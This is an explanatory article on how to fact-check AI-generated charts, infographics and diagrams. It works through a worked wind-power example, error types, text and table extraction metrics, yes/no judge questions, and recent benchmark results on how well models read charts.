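# Checking the facts in AI-generated charts, infographics and diagrams

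## What a generated graphic claims and how it can be wrong

A generated graphic is a chart, infographic, map or diagram that an AI model makes to convey information. A user types a request in ordinary words and soon gets a finished picture with a title, labels, colours and perhaps a source line. The picture contains claims that can be true or false, such as that one country has more wind power than another, that a figure was 45, or that blood flows from one chamber of the heart to another. Some of these claims are written out, but many are only drawn. A bar that is too tall misinforms a reader just as a false sentence does, but it gives a fact-checker no sentence to quote or search for.

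Suppose a user asks for a bar chart of wind power in five countries, A to E, and supplies the values 80, 60, 45, 30 and 15. An AI system can meet this request in two quite different ways.

### Pixels or a program

A text-to-image model produces the pixels of a picture directly from the written request. Some models start from random noise and remove it in steps, while others build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Both kinds have learned what charts tend to look like from a very large number of pictures, but neither has a step that multiplies 45 by a scale to set the height of a bar. The bar for C and the numeral above it are two patches of the picture, and the model can get one right and the other wrong.

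The alternative is a code-rendered chart, for which a language model writes a short plotting program that ordinary software then runs. The program holds a list of names, a list of values and an instruction to draw one bar per value. It calculates each bar's height from its value. At four pixels per unit, A gets 320 pixels, B 240, C 180, D 120 and E 60, every time the program runs. If the program also takes its labels from the list of values, each label will match its bar. The model may still type 54 into the list where the user wrote 45, in which case the label and bar will match but both be wrong. Anyone can open the program and compare its list with the request, whereas a picture from a text-to-image model has no such list to check.

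Newer image systems do more work before they draw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in April, describes a "thinking mode" in which the system reasons about the request and searches the web before making the image. This can give the system better numbers to work with, but it still doesn't calculate the drawing from them, so a figure that it looked up correctly can appear as a bar of the wrong height.

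### The image models of late 2026

People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company's 4 November announcement of its newest image model. In September the company put the number at more than 3 billion. The new count covers images of every kind, but if only one in a thousand were a chart or diagram, that would still be four million a week.

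Images 2.6 mainly adds speed, animation and finer control over edits, while OpenAI's claims about factual accuracy date from the previous version. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promises more accurate content in images that include real-world information, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says the model "improves infographic accuracy and layout". Neither document quantifies the improvement. The card's tables measure how often the system produces, blocks or lets through sexual, violent and other forbidden images. OpenAI checks every finished image for breaches of its content policies before the user sees it, but the card describes no similar check on whether the facts in an infographic are right.

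Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reports that on 16 November Google began moving Google Pics, its service for making and editing images, to Nano Banana 2.1, one of its image models. The company promises cleaner text and more precise edits. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publishes a list of limitations for the preceding model, Nano Banana 2. It warns that spelling can still go wrong and that with infographics, annotated diagrams and complex data the model "may misinterpret information or produce factually incorrect results". It tells users to check the text in any image and always verify data-driven outputs. When Google launched Nano Banana 2 in February, Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, pointed people who need the greatest factual accuracy to Nano Banana Pro, a model from November 2025.

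Cleaner text improves generated graphics but doesn't make them more accurate, and it may make checking harder for a casual reader. Nonsense words in an axis title used to reveal that a picture was generated, which gave readers reason to distrust the bars as well. When a model prints 39 in crisp type where the user asked for 30, readers have no such clue that the number may be wrong.

### Text, numbers, shapes and relations

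Suppose that the wind-power request goes to a text-to-image model, and that the picture comes back looking tidy but with these contents:

| Country | Value requested | Number printed | Height of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 54 |
| D | 30 | 39 | 30 |
| E | 15 | absent | absent |

Below the bars stands a source note with the name of a report. The user supplied no report.

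A chart like this can convey claims in four ways. The most familiar is printed text, which includes the title, country names, axis labels and source note. A checker can copy this text out of the image and treat it like any other writing. OpenAI did something similar when it tested whether Images 2.5 could give dangerous help in biology or hacking. It had the model draw an image showing its working and a final answer, then graded only the final answer. Because that answer was printed text, OpenAI could apply the same criteria it uses for language models.

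Printed numbers, such as the 39 above D, are text too, but they have to match both the request and the bars they label. The axis numbers matter more than any single label because they set the scale. If the model prints 100 at the tick that should read 80, every bar represents a different value, even though the bars haven't changed.

The geometry of the data marks also conveys values. Data marks are the shapes that stand for values, such as bars, points and pie slices, and an encoding is the rule that turns a value into something visible. In a bar chart, height is proportional to value, so at four pixels per unit the bar for C, whose requested value is 45, should be 180 pixels tall. In the faulty picture it is 216 pixels tall, which corresponds to 54. This makes it nine tenths as tall as B's bar, although C's requested value is three quarters of B's. A reader who glances at the chart without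 reading the labels will believe that C is 54, or at least that it nearly equals B, even though 54 isn't written anywhere.

The remaining claims are relations between parts. Bars have an order, a legend ties each colour to a name, and an arrow connects a cause to an effect or one stage to the next. Among *n* bars there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so the five requested values imply ten statements of the form "A has more than B". In the faulty picture, all the comparisons among the four surviving countries are correct, whether judged by the labels or the bars. Someone who checked only which country has the most wind power, or whether C is ahead of D, would find no error.

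The errors a checker finds depend on what it compares. Comparing the printed numbers with the request reveals that D's label is wrong and E is missing, but misses the error in C's bar. If the bars are compared with the request instead, C's error and the missing E show up, but D's error doesn't. Comparing labels with bars doesn't require the request and flags both C and D, but it doesn't show whether the label or the bar is wrong, or that E is missing. Comparing totals would find no error here, because C's bar and D's label are each nine units too high, so the printed numbers and the bars both add up to 224. None of these comparisons checks the source note.

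### Faithful and factual

A graphic is faithful if it agrees with the data, prompt or document it was made from. It is factual if it agrees with the world, regardless of what the model was given. People often want both and use "accuracy" for either, but a graphic can be one without being the other.

If B were a real country with wind power of 50, and the user typed 60 by mistake, a chart with a bar and label of 60 would be faithful to the input but false. A wrong value entered before the chart is drawn is one form of hidden error, because inspecting the finished chart cannot reveal it.

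Suppose a user supplies 60 from last year's table, which was right at the time, and asks for a chart of current wind power. A system with web search finds that the figure has risen to 66 and draws 66. The chart is factual but unfaithful to the user's data, which may matter a good deal if the user's article discusses the figure of 60, or if the user never learns that the system replaced it.

A checker tests faithfulness against the request and any material supplied with it, and factuality against sources about the world, which may be missing, out of date or in conflict with one another. Countries A to E do not exist, so their bars can be checked only for faithfulness. The source note is unfaithful because the user supplied no report, even if a report of that name exists. Whether the report exists and whether it contains the numbers are questions of factuality. A bare request such as "make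 an infographic about wind power" gives the model a topic but no values, so nearly everything in the picture has to be checked against sources about the world.

### Six kinds of error

Wrong text includes misspelt words, correct words in the wrong place and untrue statements. The characters in a picture are patterns of pixels, so a person or program has to recognise them before their spelling can be checked. Human readers tend to correct slightly wrong words without noticing, which makes misspellings easy to miss when proofreading.

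A wrong value may be in a printed number, as in D, or in a data mark, as in C. A printed number is either right or wrong, but for a bar, a grader has to decide how much deviation to allow. A bar drawn 182 pixels tall instead of 180 represents 45.5 instead of 45, which would mislead no reader. Graders therefore need a tolerance, and its size determines the verdict. C's bar is exactly 20 per cent too tall, so a grader who allows 20 per cent will pass it.

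In a wrong encoding, the rule that links values to shapes is broken or misleading, even if each item looks correct on its own. If the vertical axis of the wind-power chart started at 20 instead of zero, every bar would still end at the right height on the scale, and every label would still be right. But A would rise 60 units above the baseline and D only 10, so A would look six times as large as D when it is less than three times as large. E, at 15, would disappear below the axis. A designer makes a similar error by showing a doubled value with an icon twice as wide and twice as tall, because the icon then covers four times the area. Prose has no close counterpart to this error, and a grader who checks the chart item by item can miss it.

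Missing and extra items are both easy to overlook. The chart without E looks like a complete chart of four countries, so only someone who knows the request will look for a fifth. An extra item is visible, but a grader who only ticks off the requested items will overlook it. If the model had added a country F with a value of 20, that grader would give the chart the same mark as without it.

A graphic can show the wrong relations even when every word in it is correct. If two colours in a legend are swapped, the lines in those colours are matched to the wrong countries. If one arrow in a drawing of a power station is reversed, the drawing shows steam flowing backwards. Grammar usually makes clear which thing acts on which in a sentence, but in a diagram this may depend on an arrowhead a few pixels wide. An arrow can also mean "causes", "flows into", "turns into" or "comes next", so the grader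 has to decide what it means before checking whether it is right.

Finally, the source named under a chart may be invented. Language models also invent references in prose, but those usually follow a particular statement and often include a link. A source note under a chart appears to apply to every value in it, so a checker must find the report and then look for each number. If the checker can't find the report, it may not exist, or the search may have missed it.

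### A graph of days that had not happened

In October 2026 a line graph spread on social media that seemed to show online activity around Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right German party, collapsing after Ukraine struck data centres in Russia. The graph implied that Russian bots had produced the activity. *Fact Check* (2026), by the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, traces the graph to posts of 11 October, three days after the strikes began. Tomáš Zdechovský, a member of the European Parliament, was among those who shared it, and he prefaced his comment with "If confirmed".

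The graph cited no source. Its vertical axis was labeled "Activity per day", with no explanation of what counted as a unit of activity. Its horizontal axis had a date only every two weeks, so readers could not easily tell which day a point on the line belonged to. The fact-checkers enlarged the last part of the graph and overlaid a grid with one line per day. The curve continued to 15 October, four days after the graph was posted, and showed activity recovering during those four days.

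Lead Stories did not try to establish how much bot activity there had really been. It did not need to, because the graph's line extended into the future, and data about the future cannot be a record of anything. Finding this took some measuring of the line against its axis. Checking the printed words would not have helped much, since the dates were real and the title made sense. People passed on the claim that the drop followed the strikes, but that claim was not printed anywhere on the graph.

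The day after posting the graph, one user apologised and wrote that it had turned out to be AI-generated. That statement is the only evidence of the graph's origin. Google and OpenAI both now embed SynthID, an invisible watermark, in the images their models make. Such a watermark can help establish where an image came from, but not whether it is accurate, because correct and fabricated charts from the same model carry the same watermark.

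A single case cannot show how common such graphics are. *When AI Lies with Charts*, a conference paper published in June 2026, examined 100 infographics on 20 themes that the researchers had generated with Nano Banana Pro. A human expert and an AI model annotated them using a taxonomy of misleading charts that Lo and colleagues had developed earlier, along with a collection of charts from the web. They found at least one misleading element in 99 of the 100 infographics. The recurring problems were fabricated data, inconsistent encodings, unsuitable chart types, incomplete charts and misleading framing.

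The figure is striking, particularly because Nano Banana Pro is the model Google recommended for factual accuracy, but "misleading" is broader than "false". An unsuitable chart type or a slanted headline can mislead even when every value is correct, and neither is among the six kinds of error above. A single misleading element is enough to put a whole infographic among the 99, so the result is weak evidence of what share of the individual claims were wrong, which would have to be counted claim by claim. It also covers only one model, and Google and OpenAI have both released newer ones since.

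Visual design errors were about as common in the generated infographics as in the earlier collection of charts from the web. The generated infographics stood out in two categories that *When AI Lies with Charts* calls "Garbage-In" (where the data came from) and "Inconsistency" (whether the parts of a graphic agree with one another). The invented wind-power chart has the first fault in its source note and the second in countries C and D, where the labels don't match the bars. Someone who makes a bar chart in a spreadsheet can easily choose a bad axis or leave out a country, but printing 45 above a bar of 54 would take deliberate effort, because the spreadsheet takes the label and the bar from the same cell.

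## Reading text and numbers back out of the image

One way to check a generated graphic is to have a program or model read the words and values from the image, then compare them with the request. The comparison is simple arithmetic, but a mismatch can mean either that the chart is wrong or that the program or model misread a correct chart.

### Words and edit distance

Text recognition, or optical character recognition (OCR), converts patches of pixels into characters. Specialised programs do this, and so do vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. A checker can ask such a model to copy out every word in the chart.

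The usual way to compare the copy with the requested wording is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If the user asked for the title "Wind power" and the chart has "Wind powr", inserting the missing "e" corrects it, so the distance is 1. Dividing by the length of the longer string, here ten characters, gives a normalised distance of 0.1, where 0 means the strings are identical.

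Edit distance is better for comparing spelling than meaning. "Wind power rose" is four edits away from "Wind power fell" but at least five from "Wind power increased", so the opposite claim is closer than the paraphrase. Edit distance works even worse for numbers, because changing 30 to 80 takes one edit while changing 30 to 29 takes two. A checker therefore has to compare numbers as quantities and use edit distance only for the words around them.

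Vision-language models can also hide misspellings, because they have learned which words are likely. A model may copy "powr" as "power", which removes the error before anyone compares the copy with the request. Instructing the model to copy the text exactly may help, but it may still correct some errors.

### From a picture to a table

Text recognition turns the faulty wind-power chart into separate strings: four letters, four printed values, the axis numbers and a source note. It doesn't show which number belongs to which country or how tall the bars are. Chart-to-table extraction is the task of recovering the table behind a chart, with each value matched to its label.

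To measure a bar, a reader needs two axis numbers and their positions. If 0 is at the baseline and 80 is at a height of 320 pixels, C's bar measures 54. If the reader mistakes the 80 for a 60, every bar comes out at three quarters of its true value: A at 60, B at 45, C at 40.5 and D at 22.5.

Early programs carried out these steps one by one, with hand-written rules for each type of chart. In *DePlot*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) replaced these steps with a single neural network that converts the image into a table written as text. They trained it on pairs of charts and tables, some synthetic and some from websites such as Statista and Our World in Data. They wanted a language model that could not process images to be able to answer questions about the chart by using the table. General vision-language models can now both extract the table and answer the questions. Researchers now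 use DePlot mainly as a baseline for newer systems, and the scoring formula introduced with it is still widely used.

### Matching two tables

The formula treats a table as an unordered set of entries, each with a row name, a column name and a value. Suppose that the reader returned *N* entries and the reference table has *M*. An algorithm first pairs the entries one to one by their names, choosing the pairs so that the names are as similar as possible overall. For a pair with extracted value *p* and reference value *t*, the error in the value is

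*D* = min(1, |*p* − *t*| / |*t*|),

except that any error above a tolerance θ counts as 1. The error in the names, *L*, is their normalised edit distance, and it too counts as 1 above a threshold. The pair then scores

*s* = (1 − *L*) × (1 − *D*).

If *S* is the sum of these scores over all pairs, then

precision = *S* / *N*, recall = *S* / *M*, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

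Precision falls when the extracted table contains wrong or superfluous entries, and recall falls when entries are missing. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high. Liu and colleagues call the result Relative Mapping Similarity. Later work generally sets θ to 0.1 and the threshold for names to 0.5. With those settings, a correctly named value that is 5 per cent off scores 0.95, and one that is 11 per cent off scores 0. Many checkers use a simpler version in which a pair scores 1 if the names match and the value is within tolerance, and 0 otherwise, so *S* is the number of matches.

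An older score compared only the numbers and ignored the names, so it would not change if a reader swapped the values of C and D. Liu and colleagues had six people rate 50 extracted tables. The ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the new score and 0.46 with the old one.

### Two readings of the same chart

The faulty wind-power chart has two sets of values, one printed and one drawn. The request was for 80, 60, 45, 30 and 15. The results below use the simpler, all-or-nothing score with a tolerance of 10 per cent:

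| What the checker reads | Values for A to D | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed labels | 80, 60, 45, 39 | A, B, C | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.67 | C's bar |
| Bar heights | 80, 60, 54, 30 | A, B, D | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.67 | D's label |
| Both, and both must match | as above | A, B | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.44 | neither |

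The two single readings get identical scores, although they reveal different faults. Both show that E is missing, which is why recall is lower than precision. Both readings are needed to show that only two of the five requested countries are right in every respect.

Chart-to-table systems are not built to catch a label that disagrees with its bar. Their output has one cell for C, and the usual instruction to extract "the data" does not specify whether that cell should hold the 45 above the bar or the 54 that the bar represents. If the model copies the label, C will look correct in the table. A checker can avoid this by asking for the labels and the bar heights separately, or by covering the numbers above the bars, while leaving the axis numbers visible, before asking for the heights.

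### How close is close enough

A percentage tolerance allows larger errors on large values than on small ones. At 10 per cent, A's bar can be off by 8 units, but E's only by 1.5. Suppose the axis has a number every 20 units. If the model draws A at 87, the bar passes, although it visibly ends well above the 80 line. If it draws E at 17, the bar fails over a difference that few readers would notice. Relative error is undefined for a requested value of zero, because the formula would divide by zero.

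*Assessing Y-Axis Influence* (Song, Efat and Tavanapong, 2026) measures the error in axis divisions instead. It divides the difference between the two values by one fifth of the gap between axis numbers (one fifth is 4 units here) and caps the result at 1. A's error of 7 units then counts as a complete miss, and E's error of 2 units as half a miss. This comes closer to what a reader sees, but it is a poor guide for reusing the numbers, because an error of 2 in 15 may matter a great deal in a later calculation.

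*PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) gives an example from medicine, where researchers often have to recover numbers from published figures to pool the results of several trials. Two groups have means of 20.0 and 22.0 and a standard deviation of 5, so they differ by 0.40 standard deviations. If a reader gets each mean wrong by 5 per cent, in opposite directions, the difference comes out as either −0.02 or 0.82. Both readings pass a 5 per cent tolerance, even though the effect has almost disappeared in one and roughly doubled in the other.

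The choice of tolerance also changes how good a reader appears to be, so an extraction score is almost meaningless without its tolerance. On one set of 529 charts, Carstensen found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92 per cent with a tolerance of 10 per cent and 75 per cent with a tolerance of 1 per cent. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano fell from 65 to 32 per cent.

### When there is a file to read

A checker can skip the recognition step if the system drew the chart with a plotting program, and often if the chart is an SVG file, which stores a picture as written instructions for shapes and text. In an SVG file, the bar for C might be a rectangle with a height of 216, and its label the string "45". A plotting library keeps the value itself, 54, in the object that represents the figure.

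*ChartAnchor* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) grades plotting code written by models by running the code and reading the titles, axis labels, colours and data directly from the figure object, with a separate routine for each type of chart. The checker doesn't have to allow for blurred edges or misread digits, so if the request was for 45 and the object holds 54, the chart is wrong.

Checking the file also has pitfalls. An SVG gives a bar's height in drawing units, so the checker has to work out the scale from the axis. Some programs save letters as outlines, which the checker must recognise by shape, as it would in a pixel image. A file can also contain things that no viewer sees, such as a label behind a bar or beyond the edge of the picture. A chart can therefore pass every test on its file but lack a number on screen, so it makes sense to inspect the finished image as well.

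None of this helps with a picture from a text-to-image model. Software can trace the picture's outlines and save them as an SVG, but it estimates the coordinates from pixels, so they are as prone to error as any other reading of the image.

### How accurately models recover tables

Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, show how much readers depend on printed values. They compared models on ChartQA, an older collection of charts from the web, many with the values printed on them, and on a new set of 1,000 charts that they drew from World Bank statistics. The new charts have no printed values and on average seven times as many data points. The scores are F1, by the formula above, out of 100:

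| Model | ChartQA | World Bank charts |
|---|---|---|
| DePlot | 88 | 23 |
| TinyChart | 95 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 88 |

TinyChart, like DePlot, is a specialist chart model, and its developers trained it on other charts from the ChartQA collection. Its lead on ChartQA did not carry over to unfamiliar charts. Scores for the general models varied widely, both between models and between chart types. GPT-5.1 scored 68 on grouped bars but only 29 on area charts, where filled bands overlap or stack. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95 and 79 on the same chart types. The World Bank charts differ from ChartQA in several ways, so the missing labels cannot explain the whole gap. Still, a checker needs to read a mark against an axis to find the fault in C's bar, and several capable models did this badly on these charts.

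Reading the same chart several times helps a little. Berkane and colleagues asked a model for up to 20 tables per chart, lined up their rows and columns, and took the median value for each cell. If three readings of C's bar are 54, 53 and 45, the median is 53, and the 45 has no effect. The gain on the World Bank charts ranged from less than 1 point for TinyChart to 8 points for Seed 1.6 Flash, a general model that started at 35. Charts on which the readings disagreed more also tended to have lower scores, but the correlation was modest (between −0.30 and −0.37, depending on the measure of disagreement), and disagreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

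Longer numbers on an axis can also make models read a chart less accurately. Song and colleagues took tables of values between 0 and 10, multiplied them by successive powers of ten, and drew each version in the same style. The shapes stayed the same while the numbers on the axis grew longer. GPT-4o's average error rose from 3.4 of the small axis divisions described above with one-digit values to 13 with 13-digit values. DePlot's rose from 0.5 to 12, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's hardly changed, from 0.4 to 0.6. None of these three models is newer than early 2025, and later ones may do better. Some of the models improved when the researchers included the axis numbers in the prompt, which is easy to do when the checker knows what those numbers should be.

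Small specialised models can still compete with large general ones at reading charts. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.84 for PaddleOCR-VL, a model for reading documents, against 0.73 for a general model with 72 billion parameters. The developers used their own test set of 1,801 charts, so this is weaker evidence than a result on a public test set.

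Carstensen compared general models with DePlot on two collections of synthetic charts, counting a number as correct if it was within 5 per cent. On 300 charts of six types, the nine general models scored from 79 to 96 per cent, and DePlot scored 74. Most of the gap came from box plots, which show the spread of a set of values. DePlot returned a single number for each box, as if it were a bar. On the second collection, which came from one of DePlot's training sources, DePlot scored 87 per cent, about level with the two best general models and ahead of the other four. The scoring did not check which series a number belonged to, so a model that swapped the values of two lines would lose no marks.

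A check that reads values back from a chart depends on the accuracy of the reference table. The study's first version wrongly concluded that every general model beat DePlot on both collections. For 427 of the 529 charts in the second collection, the scoring program had used the category labels, which were years, as the correct values. When Carstensen compared the models' answers with the right column, the general models' lead on that collection disappeared. Carstensen also found mistakes in the reference tables of eight charts from the first collection, including columns that the charts did not show.

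### Thirty types of chart

*ChartAnchor* covers 30 types of chart, far more than just bars and lines. Li and colleagues assembled 8,068 charts, each with its data table and the code that draws it. About four fifths come from charts that people had published on the web, and the rest are new charts drawn from data in older collections. The researchers tested 24 models on two tasks. In one, the model is given a chart and its column headings and fills in the table. In the other, it writes a program that reproduces the chart.

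In the first task a row counts as correct only if every field in it is within tolerance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best and were nearly level:

| Tolerance for numbers | GPT-5, F1 | Gemini 3 Pro, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 18 | 18 |
| 5 per cent | 46 | 46 |
| 10 per cent | 55 | 55 |

The exact scores understate performance, because nobody can tell from an unlabelled bar whether it stands for 45.3 or 45.4, and a row with four correct fields and one slightly wrong one counts as a failure. The scores at 10 per cent tolerance are harder to excuse, although the collection includes three-dimensional surfaces, dense heatmaps and other charts that people also struggle to read.

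The tolerance for names also lets errors through. At the 5 per cent level, two names match if they are no more than three edits apart. This allows for small errors in long names, but the countries A to E are all one edit apart, so a table that swapped C and D would pass. Normalised edit distance avoids this problem because one edit in a one-letter name gives a distance of 1, the maximum.

In the second task, 92 per cent of GPT-5's programs ran. The charts they drew matched the originals better in form than in content, scoring 92 out of 100 for layout and 86 for titles but 47 for data. The data score is the number of matching entries divided by the number of distinct entries in the two charts together. A copy can have the right title, axes and arrangement of panels but the wrong values, and anyone who judges it by its general appearance will miss the errors.

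### Questions that a chart cannot answer

A checker can ask the model specific questions, such as how much wind power E has, instead of asking for the whole table. The faulty chart has no bar for E, so the model should answer that the chart doesn't show it. But a model that has seen many complete charts may supply a plausible figure. If that figure happens to be 15, the checker won't notice the omission.

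Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CHARTHAL*, tested 15 models for hallucination, that is, for answers with content that the chart does not support or that contradicts it. They took charts from scientific papers, had a model draft questions and answers, and had experts check and correct them. The 1,062 questions are of three types. Descriptive questions ask for something visible in the chart, reasoning questions require a calculation or an inference, and open-ended questions invite analysis or prediction. Each type comes in four versions:

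| Relation to the chart | Example for the wind-power chart | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Which country has the tallest bar? | 239 |
| Irrelevant | Who invented the bicycle? | 269 |
| About missing information | What is the value for E? | 344 |
| Based on a false premise | Why does D have more than B? | 210 |

The examples are invented, but the categories and counts come from the benchmark. GPT-4o scores each answer 1 if it contains no hallucination and 0 if it does.

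Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model, came first with 54 per cent overall, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 49 and GPT-5 with 34. More than three quarters of the questions have no answer in the chart, so these totals mainly measure whether a model responds that it cannot answer. On normal questions, GPT-5 scored about 70 per cent and the smaller GPT-5-mini 80, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored only 51. On questions with false premises, GPT-5 scored 17 to 20 per cent, depending on how long it reasoned, and several open-weight models got none right. In general, more reasoning made little difference.

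All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores are weak evidence of how often their successors invent a value. The test's design is still useful for building a checker. A question such as "What is the value for E?" presupposes that E is in the chart. Asking the model to list the countries it can see, then using a program to check whether any are missing, is safer. Yes/no questions carry the same risk because they can also contain false premises.

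### Descriptions of charts

A third way to read a chart back is to have a model describe it in prose. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartFI*, tested seven models on this with 896 charts from research papers, most of them with several panels. Each model had to write at least 150 words about each chart. The score for faithfulness is

faithfulness = 1 − (number of wrong statements / number of all statements).

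Gemini 3.1 Pro decided which statements were wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 0.950, Gemini 3 Flash 0.947 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.871. Llama 4 Scout scored lowest, at 0.735. The models often assigned a colour to the wrong category, and they misread bar heights and line positions, particularly where the chart had no printed values. A wrong reading could lead to a false statement about a trend or a maximum.

A score of 0.95 is much better than any in *ChartAnchor*, but describing a chart is an easier task. A writer can choose what to mention, and "the line rises steadily" is easier to get right than twelve separate values. Errors also add up. If each statement has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, only 36 per cent of descriptions with 20 statements will have no errors.

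Before choosing a grader, Wang, Shao and colleagues compared two ways of checking a description of a chart. In one, a model looked at the chart and judged the statements directly. In the other, a model extracted the data from the chart and then wrote a program to test the statements against them. Direct judgement did better, and its best version had an F1 of 0.91 at finding errors. The programs sometimes ran without trouble but tested the wrong thing. For instance, a program meant to confirm that points formed a cluster in some region might check only that the region contained at least one point. Errors in the extracted data caused further mistakes.

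This is a reason not to assume that extraction followed by code is always the stronger check, though the comparison used only 16 descriptions, with 938 points to verify. Its claims were also loosely worded, so a model had to write a new test for each one. When the user has supplied a table, as in the wind-power request, the comparison is always the same and a person can write the program once, so extraction becomes the main source of error.

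### What the newest models still misread

The successors to the models in these studies see better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The 544 questions are easy for people, and more than half come with a picture. The tasks include reading text, counting objects, identifying colours, following arrows and reading simple charts.

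The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and in a stricter test a model passes a group only if it answers all four correctly four times in a row. The same five models passed 86 per cent of the groups on average. In the vision category, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, passing 90 per cent of the groups, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 62 per cent. A checker needs this kind of consistency to read dozens of labels and bars without a mistake.

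Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path was the largest group, at 31 per cent of all wrong answers, and miscounting made up another 23 per cent. A model needs the same abilities to find the top of a bar, follow a line or count the countries in a chart. Knowing how charts work does not make up for seeing a bar in the wrong place.

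Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to high did little to help them read charts and arrows. The share of groups passed rose by an average of 5 percentage points for charts and 2 for arrows, compared with 30 for logical deduction. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail. A model makes much the same mistake in proofreading when it reads "powr" as "power".

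The 73 per cent is the share of errors due to perception, not the share of answers that were wrong. It also depends on the mixture of questions, 58 per cent of which had pictures. A language model sorted the errors by cause, and a second model, working separately, put the share at 72 per cent. Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that earlier models got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than for everyday pictures. Only 28 of the questions were about charts, and the study gives no separate accuracy for them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test from the same month with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses, so the pattern does not depend on one selection of questions.

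The models in *Humanity's First Exam* also had to work without tools. A checker can enlarge part of a chart or run a program that finds the edges of the bars, and may do better as a result. Asking a second model to read the image is less reliable than it seems, because the models tended to fail on the same pictures. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, while the models made few mistakes on the other three.

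## Asking a vision model yes/no questions about the graphic

A checker can test a chart against its request by turning the request into yes/no questions, such as "Does the chart show five countries?", and giving them to a vision-language model with the picture. This doesn't require recovering the whole table. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. The questions can cover the title, icons and legend as well as the values. The method has become the most common way to grade generated infographics.

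The idea comes from *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which paired 4,000 requests for everyday pictures with 25,000 automatically generated questions. *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to infographics, using 5,259 questions and 600 requests for 30 types of graphic.

### From a request to a list of questions

Tang and colleagues collected 42,315 real infographics from the publishers Statista and Visual Capitalist and from an existing research collection. They sorted them by type and picked 600 that were legible and different from one another. For each one, they had a model describe the layout in a paragraph of at most ten sentences and copy out the data, with instructions to leave out colours, fonts, logos, footnotes and data sources. People then corrected the description and the data, which together became the request.

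A language model then turns each sentence of the description into one question that the judge can answer from the picture alone. For example, a question based on "this chart has numbers inside its bars" has to identify the chart, because the judge doesn't see the neighbouring sentences.

A description rarely says that every item in the data should appear, or that a bar for 60 should be twice as tall as a bar for 30. Visualisation experts therefore wrote general requirements, which a language model adapts to each chart. Every chart gets a question about completeness (are all the items there, with none added?) and one about encoding (are the sizes in proportion to the values?). A chart also gets a question about order if the request specifies one, and a question about whether the printed numbers contradict one another if the request calls for them.

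The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gets the picture and a question and answers 1 or 0. It may answer 1 only if the picture clearly meets the requirement. Anything partial, ambiguous or illegible gets a 0. Tang and colleagues chose this model because its scores followed human graders' scores more closely than the other models' did.

They call the questions "atomic", but many combine several requirements. One question about a treemap, a chart made of nested rectangles, lists nine car brands, and the judge may answer yes only if it finds all nine and no others. Another gives the values of seven regions and asks whether their areas are in proportion. A "no" to either question means that at least one item is wrong, but doesn't identify which. The share of questions that a graphic passes therefore doesn't measure how many of its claims are right.

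### Ten types of question

Three experts went through 300 of the infographics and agreed on ten types of question:

| Type | Subject of the question |
|---|---|
| Title and subtitle | Wording and position of the headings |
| Chart type | Overall form, such as a bar chart or a map |
| Decoration | Icons and illustrations that carry no data |
| Annotations | Printed values, callouts and explanatory text |
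| Axes | Axis labels, tick marks, gridlines and ranges |
| Legend | The key that links colours or shapes to categories |
| Data marks | The bars, points or regions themselves |
| Completeness | Missing or superfluous items |
| Ordering | The sequence of the items |
| Encoding | The match between values and sizes, colours or positions |

These types cover misspelt titles, wrong values, distorted scales, missing countries and swapped legend colours. None of them covers invented sources.

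### Seven questions about the wind-power chart

Suppose that the request for the wind-power chart also specified the title "Wind power", gigawatts as the unit and an order from highest to lowest, and that the faulty picture got all of this right. A short list of questions might look like this:

| Question | Type | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the title read "Wind power"? | Title | Yes |
| Is the main visual a bar chart? | Chart type | Yes |
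| Does the vertical axis give the unit as gigawatts? | Axes | Yes |
| Do the bars run from tallest to shortest? | Ordering | Yes |
| Does the chart show exactly five countries: A, B, C, D and E? | Completeness | No, E is missing |
| Are the bar lengths in proportion to 80, 60, 45, 30 and 15? | Encoding | No, C's bar is too tall |
| Do the labels read 80, 60, 45, 30 and 15? | Annotations | No, D's label reads 39 |

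Four of the seven answers are yes, so the chart scores 4/7, or about 0.57. As a whole, it fails.

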